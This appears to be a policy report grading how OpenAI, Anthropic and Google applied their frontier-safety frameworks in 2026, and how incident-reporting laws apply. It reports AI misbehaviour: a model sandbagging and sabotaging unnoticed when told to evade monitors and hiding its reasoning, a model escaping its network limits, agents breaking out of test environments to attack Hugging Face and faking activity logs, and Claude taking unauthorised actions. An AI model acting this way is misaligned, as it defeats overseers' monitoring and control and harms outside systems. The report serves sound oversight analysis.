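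OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

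In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If Astra reveals less in its reasoning, some of that drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitors missed. The honeypot results suggest a real improvement, because those tests measured whether the model went after a target. But OpenAI released Astra knowing that monitoring, one of the two protections it relied on in case the model was misaligned, had become weaker in some respects.

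### A second escape and a wider pause

On 20 September a research model in training got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot for help with a question. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. Under the procedure OpenAI had published a month earlier, staff should have paused the run after 30 minutes unless they could show that the alarm was false, so OpenAI appears to have missed its own deadline by about two hours.

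OpenAI then went much further than it had in August, pausing all training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models until it had done more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and confirmed that it had closed the gap. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quoted the company's explanation: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". This assumption in its argument for safety had turned out to be false, so OpenAI stopped the work that depended on it.

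Work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The full pause was probably shorter, because OpenAI's own report says it stopped the affected run first and "subsequently" decided to pause the others. It was still the broadest hold of the year, and OpenAI imposed it after an incident, without any new capability finding. No published OpenAI rule appears to have required such a broad pause. OpenAI also decided to start a fresh run instead of resuming training of the escaped model, which meant giving up at least some of the computing already done.

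The exit condition was better than the one for Critical models, because OpenAI had to verify a repair and test it, and could have failed at either. But OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the condition. It published its account of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after work resumed.

### Safety cases and the November safeguards

On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI tried to turn this experience into general rules by publishing guidelines for safety cases covering technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misaligned behaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that nobody has seen before. It was still working on a framework to make the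 practices official. The September report had already referred to "our safety case", so OpenAI was evidently using some version of the method before it had settled what a good safety case should contain.

OpenAI resumed frontier training without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI also used its strongest models to attack the new barriers and look for gaps. On 9 November it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads, according to OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

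Nine days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported two that directly address the September failure. A training job should stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

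The 35-second limit is far shorter than two and a half hours, but the clock starts only when someone or something gives the order. In September, the automatic stop failed and nobody stepped in quickly, so the automatic stop matters more than the time limit. These measures respond mainly to incidents, and they apply well beyond models rated Critical.

### Did the framework guide OpenAI?

On 7 August OpenAI wrote that the framework had already guided it through earlier changes in capability. It gave the example of June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards as its models were approaching the High threshold for biology. It said it was applying the same principle to Astra.

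The claim is true of some of OpenAI's actions. The framework gave OpenAI a definition to test Astra against and a reason to treat a strong test score as a company-wide problem. The finding led OpenAI to monitor Astra more closely, pause some work with it and limit its cyber tools. Without a threshold written in advance, OpenAI might well have announced the same test scores as a product achievement.

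The order of events casts some doubt on the broader claim. Weeks before OpenAI tested Astra, agents running on other models had already left their test environments. Without a person directing them, they had found unknown flaws in real systems and combined them into an attack on another company. That is close to the definition of Critical. Yet on 7 August OpenAI repeated that it had assessed Sol as High, and it later called Astra the first model it had placed at the top level. It did not publish a rating for the research prototype that led the attack.

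OpenAI could argue that Hugging Face is not a hardened critical system, and the definition requires success against many of them. It could also argue that no single agent necessarily had the capability, because hundreds of agents worked together, sharing discoveries and using huge amounts of computing. But this second argument points to a gap in the framework, which rates models one at a time. A group of agents running on models rated below Critical, or not publicly rated at all, can apparently do some of the damage that the top threshold is meant to warn about.

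The framework also did little to cause the biggest stoppages, though it had more influence over how OpenAI labelled and released Astra. The company's two-week pause in training almost certainly began before the Astra finding, and its September pause followed an escape. On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

### Criticism and OpenAI's replies

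Much of the outside criticism was about the weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely conceded this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, which also reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, had demanded a law requiring companies to publish records of what they asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Delangue had earlier told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had always monitored its riskiest workloads closely and had now widened the monitoring. In saying so, OpenAI conceded the main point, since the cyber evaluation that led to the break-in should have been among the riskiest workloads.

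Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for details, and Alabama's issued a subpoena. In its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI said the ordinary product safeguards in the standard ChatGPT setup could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is useful evidence about the risk to customers, but it is little evidence of safety in the laboratory. OpenAI runs such evaluations with reduced safeguards, so the test environment has to contain the models without them.

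OpenAI invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August. But OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That period covers the attack on Hugging Face but leaves out most of the following week, when agents attacked OpenAI's own network, and the warning that an internal team had seen in late May. OpenAI's management was most open to criticism for its conduct during the periods left out.

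Forlini raised another objection, about the new monitoring, citing research, some of it from Anthropic, that shows a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real aims. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. Two weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that Astra could evade its monitors when told to. This does not refute Pachocki, but it makes the objection harder to dismiss.

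Reactions to the August pause were warmer. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and a possible guide for other companies. She argued that labs should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, and that no fixed delay could guarantee this. Freedman was more guarded, telling Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

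### Grades

The grades below are for OpenAI's handling of Astra under the April 2025 framework. The last row covers the separate monitoring procedure that OpenAI published in August.

| Step | What OpenAI did | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Acted on "cannot rule out", a weaker finding than the text required, when this meant delaying a major model | Kept under pressure for Astra; no published rating for the research model behind the July attack |
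| Verification | Confirmed the rating after 25 days, once it considered the safeguards ready; named no outside body that agreed | Kept when it cost little |
| Notification | Told the White House voluntarily | No grade, because the framework contains no such duty |
| Hold | Paused some Astra work and the largest training run; let other Astra work continue | Kept in part |
| Public disclosure | Published safety findings on the day of release, as promised for major deployments; also announced the first warning, which it had not promised to do | Kept when it cost little |
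| Exit condition | Described the safeguards needed and declared that Astra had them on the day it announced the rating | Kept when it cost little |
| 30-minute stop rule, 20 September | Raised the alert on time, but let the run continue for about two hours past the deadline | Kept late |

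## What did Anthropic and Google do when their models neared or crossed thresholds?

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out a dangerous capability in Astra. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons fifteen months earlier. Since then, Anthropic has followed some of its rules, rewritten others, and held back models when no rule required it. Both its admirers and its critics tend not to distinguish between these responses.

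### The 2023 promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was stricter, meant to prevent misuse of models and theft of their weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later, as it explained when it rewrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

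Anthropic's policy was to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level and the safeguards weren't ready. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund report that the company described this policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

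The pause promise had an exception from the start. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing towards a global catastrophe. The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception considerably by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers took the promise to be firm.

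Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. Its public log of the policy (Anthropic, 2026) lists a round of tests finished three days late, tests that left out basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, and tests in one area that staff had not designed to show the required safety margin. The company judged the risk minimal, which is believable for the models of 2024. In response, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance.

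By July 2026, Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions, five of them that year. The latest version on its current policy page (2026) is 3.4.

| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Sets up the safety levels and the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Doubles the testing interval; widens the exception for careless rivals |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI that does AI research in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
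| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Removes more kinds of insider from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pause promise; adds Risk Reports and a safety roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, a say in outside reviews |
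| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | The text in force when Anthropic declared its AI research threshold met |

### Claude Opus 4 and the footnote

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 safeguards switched on because it could not rule out that the model could give serious help to someone with basic scientific training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. OpenAI's framework lacked this "cannot rule out" trigger.

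The main new safeguard was classifiers, smaller models that scan what users ask and what Claude writes, and block dangerous material as it appears. Anthropic says it made these classifiers more accurate because it had to comply with the standard. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because the launch depended on the result. Anthropic also says that it could meet the standard "at reasonable costs". Nobody outside the company has shown that the safeguards delayed Opus 4, so this was a moderately difficult test of the protocol.

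In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a gap in its safeguard classifiers that it had missed for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. As a result, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, but the estimate stayed within the range it calls low.

The security half of ASL-3 is less convincing. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic amended a footnote about insiders, meaning employees and others with access to its systems. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state.

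Anthropic called the revision minor, but it narrowed the requirement. The old standard covered, for example, an engineer who knows the company's monitoring well and decides to steal the weights for money, but the new one did not. The public log gives no reason for the timing. The change gained Anthropic little if it already met the old standard, which would otherwise have been an obstacle to the launch. Outsiders can't tell which was the case, though the log at least let them see that the text had changed.

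### The threshold for automated research

Biology was an easier case for Anthropic than AI research, because the company had the biology safeguards nearly ready. Anthropic had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate" the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to write an affirmative case, a document identifying how a model with aims of its own might do damage and explaining what the company had done about it.

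On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but said that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than the company would like. Anthropic had made a similar admission about the previous model, Opus 4.5, and had promised then to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly stronger model, which it did.

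Two weeks later, version 3.0 abolished AI R&D-4 and the duty to write an affirmative case. A single threshold, about as demanding as the higher of the old pair, replaced both. This is close to a textbook example of a rule that changed before it applied. The sabotage report included much of what an affirmative case would have, so Anthropic probably wasn't trying to avoid the work. But the report was voluntary, whereas crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case.

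### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Version 3.0 also removed the language that implied Anthropic would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable. Anthropic explained that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were out before the results came in. Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and that some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to build. It cited the research institute RAND, which says its own top standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible".

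The central argument was that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful of them set the pace, and the developer that stopped loses its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), later put rough numbers on this reasoning. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance when somebody else does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely.

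This calculation assumes that nobody follows Anthropic's example. If a pause might persuade the other companies to slow down, and AI would then have a 95% chance of going well, pausing is the better choice on these invented figures when the chance of persuading them is above 57%. If Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals, say 65% against 60%, that chance only has to be above one in seven. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic thinks it is than its rivals, and a company is badly placed to judge that about itself.

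Anthropic also complained that its old policy created what Williams and Freund describe as a perverse incentive. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. Any strict rule that a company enforces on itself creates the same problem. Having someone else make the declaration would also have removed the incentive.

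The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. Its own commitments are modest and include keeping the ASL-3 protections. Protection against theft by governments has become an industry recommendation. Anthropic will adopt stronger measures if other developers do or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a serious effort to match any rival whose safeguards are more effective, provided the cost is comparable. This improves on OpenAI's clause about rivals, which can only weaken OpenAI's safeguards, though "comparable" is open to broad interpretation.

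In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. The goals are not "hard commitments", but Anthropic has met at least one of them almost three months early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for attacking its own biological weapons classifiers and compared the system's findings with those of outside bug hunters.

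Some critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise by changing its policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change an abandonment of the company's experiment in voluntary self-government, but also said that halting because of the old policy would have been "weird" and would have looked like self-sabotage. Williams and Freund were rather hostile to the change at first but became more favourable. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to be honest about a constraint than to keep a commitment it wouldn't follow. They still worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would not raise the alarm as credibly as a pause would have.

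Going by the policy's literal text, "broken" is too strong a word. No model had triggered a pause, and the footnote about rivals would probably have excused Anthropic if one had. But for more than two years the company let people believe it had made a firmer promise than it had, and it benefited from that belief. Anthropic was open about restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels", but a precommitment is supposed to prevent exactly that kind of change.

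### Meeting the new threshold

The higher level was reached within nine months. Anthropic meets the threshold in version 3.4 when it observes or expects the pace of progress to double, with two years' worth of normal progress made in one, and when AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the acceleration.

Outside reviewers had pressed Anthropic on automated R&D since its first Risk Report. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered the period to July, put the acceleration in research progress at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, 1.5% below the threshold. No measurement of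 research progress is precise enough to settle a difference that small. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the relevant researchers at Anthropic and METR leaned towards thinking they had not.

On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article written with a bot but built on quotations from the filings, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. In a safety document dated 9 November for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had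 said that the model by itself did not appear to meet the threshold.

Declaring the threshold met based on a forecast was the cautious choice, because test scores show that research has sped up only after the research has happened. Anthropic acknowledged in the same filing that it had missed an earlier acceleration until after it happened. But the declaration led to very little new action. Under the 2025 policy, a speed-up on this scale would have called for a security standard designed to resist attacks by governments, or a pause until Anthropic had one. Under version 3.4, Anthropic pursues roadmap goals it had already planned to pursue, such as keeping central records of important AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour.

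In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted that a leading developer would move a threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would act as if a model had crossed it if the model fell short but seemed dangerous. If he is right, the thresholds add little to the company's own judgment. Anthropic's later conduct fits his prediction fairly well.

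### Mythos

Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public drew more attention than any other act of restraint in early 2026, but no threshold prompted it. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it said the model could find thousands of unfixed flaws across all the major browsers and operating systems. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company limited access to around forty companies. The newsletter also reports that an unauthorised group got in on the day of the announcement, through a contractor's access to one of the outside firms.

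Hacking was never a formal category in the Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions listed it only as a capability under assessment, and version 3.0, released about six weeks before the Mythos announcement, dropped all references to it. Anthropic therefore relied on its own judgment, not its policy, when it withheld its most dangerous model of the spring. The decision reflects well on the company's judgment, but it does not support the idea that developers are careful because of written thresholds. Without a written threshold, outsiders also had no standard for judging when a wider release would be justified.

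Anthropic slowed down again in the summer, after Claude took unauthorised actions during testing. In August the company said it saw no need to pause, but on 1 September Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused some training environments to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around them. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams temporarily stopped building new features. Like OpenAI's broadest pauses, this slowdown followed incidents and had little to do with any capability threshold.

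### The six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Amodei, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. Anthropic wanted time to secure the weights better and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision, and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

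News reports disagreed about what Anthropic was delaying. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a hold on training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week hold on release. According to the essay, the six-week delay applies only to pretraining. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, without setting a date, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

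Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. The delay looks smaller relative to Anthropic's own speed. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in early November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. At that pace, even a year with six weeks of no progress would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before, and other kinds of research can continue while pretraining is delayed.

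Readers on LessWrong asked whether the delay was real. One, posting as Archimedes, suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend time and computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that such a public sham would invite whistleblowers. The suspicion is reasonable, and nothing Anthropic has published rules it out, because the company had never announced a training schedule. The staff transfers are harder to reconcile with a sham. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

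The delay also benefited Anthropic. Nolan reports that the company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, less than two weeks after their debut. Days before that debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 people protested outside its offices on the day of the debut. Announcing restraint helps a company facing such criticism. Investors may have been reacting to other parts of the news, so the share price is weak evidence that the delay cost nothing, but it is hard to argue that investors punished the company.

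It is unclear why Anthropic chose to delay, since version 3.4 did not require it. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's prospectus as saying that it would not slow down alone. Yet the delay began in the same month that Anthropic declared its research threshold met, and its stated purposes, better security for the weights and better alignment, resemble what the 2025 policy would have required at that point. Amodei did not connect the two when he announced the delay. The old rule may have described a sensible response, and Anthropic may have arrived at a shorter version of it independently after deleting the rule.

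Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to meet a standard before continuing, whereas in January it will continue if it is satisfied. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports another, more definite voluntary step: after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models, which it calls an experiment. Amodei also wrote that if the company came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, it would stop. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was sceptical of the confidence behind that statement, and observed that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't.

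### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's framework sets early alert thresholds that require planning instead of a halt. Two models reached such thresholds in 2025. Google reported in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the critical level within months. It sped up its work on safeguards and began a response plan. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it added precautions. Google released both models. This complied with its framework, which required little sacrifice at the alert threshold.

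The sharper dispute was over when and how much Google told the public. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and opened it to free users within days, but published no safety documentation for 22 days. The first version was short and did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A later, fuller version reported the cyber alert. Google said the March release was experimental and that documentation would come with the finished product. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the commitments it made at Seoul, which include being open about how it applies its framework.

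Those commitments set no deadline, so Google can argue that it technically didn't break them, but the argument is weak. A model that millions of people can use poses the same risks whether or not the company calls it "experimental", and this one had triggered a warning. If that label postpones the duty to publish, any developer can delay publishing by using it.

### Grades

| Case | What kind of conduct | Grade |
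|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testing rules, 2023–24 | Rule followed, with lapses | Kept late or in part |
| ASL-3 misuse safeguards, May 2025 | Rule followed at moderate cost; classifiers later proved to have an eleven-month gap | Kept in part |
| ASL-3 security, May 2025 | Rule rewritten eight days before launch | Changed before it applied |
| Affirmative case for automated research, February 2026 | Rule rewritten two weeks after Anthropic called the threshold hard to rule out | Changed before it applied |
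| Promise to pause, February 2026 | Rule rewritten before any model triggered it | Changed before it applied |
| New research threshold, November 2026 | Rule followed so far; it asks mainly for work already planned | Kept when it cost little |
| Mythos restriction, April 2026 | Restraint that no rule required | No grade |
| Anthropic's training pauses, summer 2026 | Restraint after incidents; no threshold required it | No grade |
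| Six-week delay, November 2026 | Restraint that no rule required, at some cost | No grade |
| Google's alerts, 2025 | Rule followed | Kept when it cost little |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro documentation, 2025 | Rule followed after the release | Kept late |

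## Who outside the company has to be told, and were they told in time?

Google published its safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model. It missed no legal deadline, because neither the United States nor the European Union had one in force in the spring of 2025. By December 2026, California and the EU had deadlines in force, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the new deadlines start only after something has gone wrong, and none requires a developer to tell a government within days that an unreleased model has turned out to be dangerous.

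### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

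SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model, but only if they lead to death or injury. So if a foreign government stole the weights of a model that OpenAI rates Critical, OpenAI would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until it led to death or injury. The third kind is harm above the state's threshold for catastrophe, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which counts even if nobody is harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

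OpenAI did not have to report the break-in at Hugging Face either, according to the state. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law requires reports only of deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

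The exclusion is narrower than that, because it applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Mission Local reports that the agents also faked parts of their activity logs, which looks much like deceiving a developer to get around its monitoring. The state could still argue that none of this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but that judgment is debatable.

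Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required yearly outside audits, which SB 53 does not. After the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, Singer and eleven others, 2026), defends the law as a first step that gives policymakers evidence they would otherwise lack, but it too concludes that California must make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

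It is hard to check whether companies obey even the existing rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027.

The closest thing to capability reporting in SB 53 is a separate duty on large developers to send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summary would include a finding that a company's own agents might escape and attack others, but it might not include a finding that criminals could misuse the model after release, because that risk does not come from internal use. The legislators wrote that incident reports would help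 the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge", but they did not require developers to report when a capability emerges.

Word of a dangerous finding may get out faster through employees. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage these risks if they go to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. A company that wanted to keep a finding quiet would therefore run the risk that anyone who had worked on the tests might report it.

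### OpenAI's legal framework

Large developers in California must also publish a safety framework and comply with it, and can now be fined for breaking it. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, and also uses it as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's rules. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and "harmful manipulation". Harmful manipulation is close to persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its Preparedness Framework a year earlier. However, OpenAI calls its work on harmful manipulation exploratory.

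OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in its Preparedness Framework, which it keeps partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Breaking that promise would therefore probably not violate the separate framework that California enforces, although lying about it could still be an offence. Making frameworks binding has the awkward side effect of giving developers a reason to put their strictest promises in a different document, to reduce the risk of fines.

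OpenAI has an internal plan for responding to incidents. Staff assess how serious an event is, investigate and contain it, and work out whether any law requires a report. If one does, OpenAI says it will report within the legal deadline. It also considers whether to contact anyone voluntarily. A model reaching the framework's top tier of danger does not by itself start this process.

### New York and Illinois

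New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers much less time. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, written before the final amendments, put the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

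Governor Kathy Hochul signed those amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that she had complained the original bill lacked "adequate specificity", and that the amendments brought it closer to California's law. A 72-hour deadline is an improvement only for events that count as incidents. If New York's officials read the shared definitions as California's have, another event like the one at Hugging Face could go unreported there too. But the department has broad power to write rules and could use it to settle doubtful cases in advance. Illinois has also passed a law with incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

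### The European Union

Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", or once the developer knows that it will. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has these capabilities, so in practice the Commission learns that somebody is building a very large model, not that testers have found something alarming. The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned that hundreds of models might pass this threshold within a few years.

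That chapter belongs to the Code of Practice, a voluntary text that developers can follow to show that they are complying with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that they may also show this in other ways. A developer that signs has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each deadline runs from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must then update the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the reports, at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

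These categories fit the events of 2026 much better than California's do. A five-day limit for reporting the Hugging Face attack would have run out on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public. The Code's reports go to officials, not the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI also filed one.

The Code also requires signatories to tell the AI Office about their models' capabilities. Each signatory must estimate in its safety framework when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any it has built. It must also submit a Model Report with its test results, including samples of what the model did, by the time it puts the model on the European market. The company can take up to 15 extra business days if it provides an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must update the report if a later change in the model's capabilities seriously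 undermines the case for the model's safety.

The Code's weakness is that it doesn't require a Model Report until release. OpenAI first warned about Astra 27 days before releasing it, and the Code would not have required a Model Report during that time. The Code never requires one for a model that a company keeps for itself, like the research prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face.

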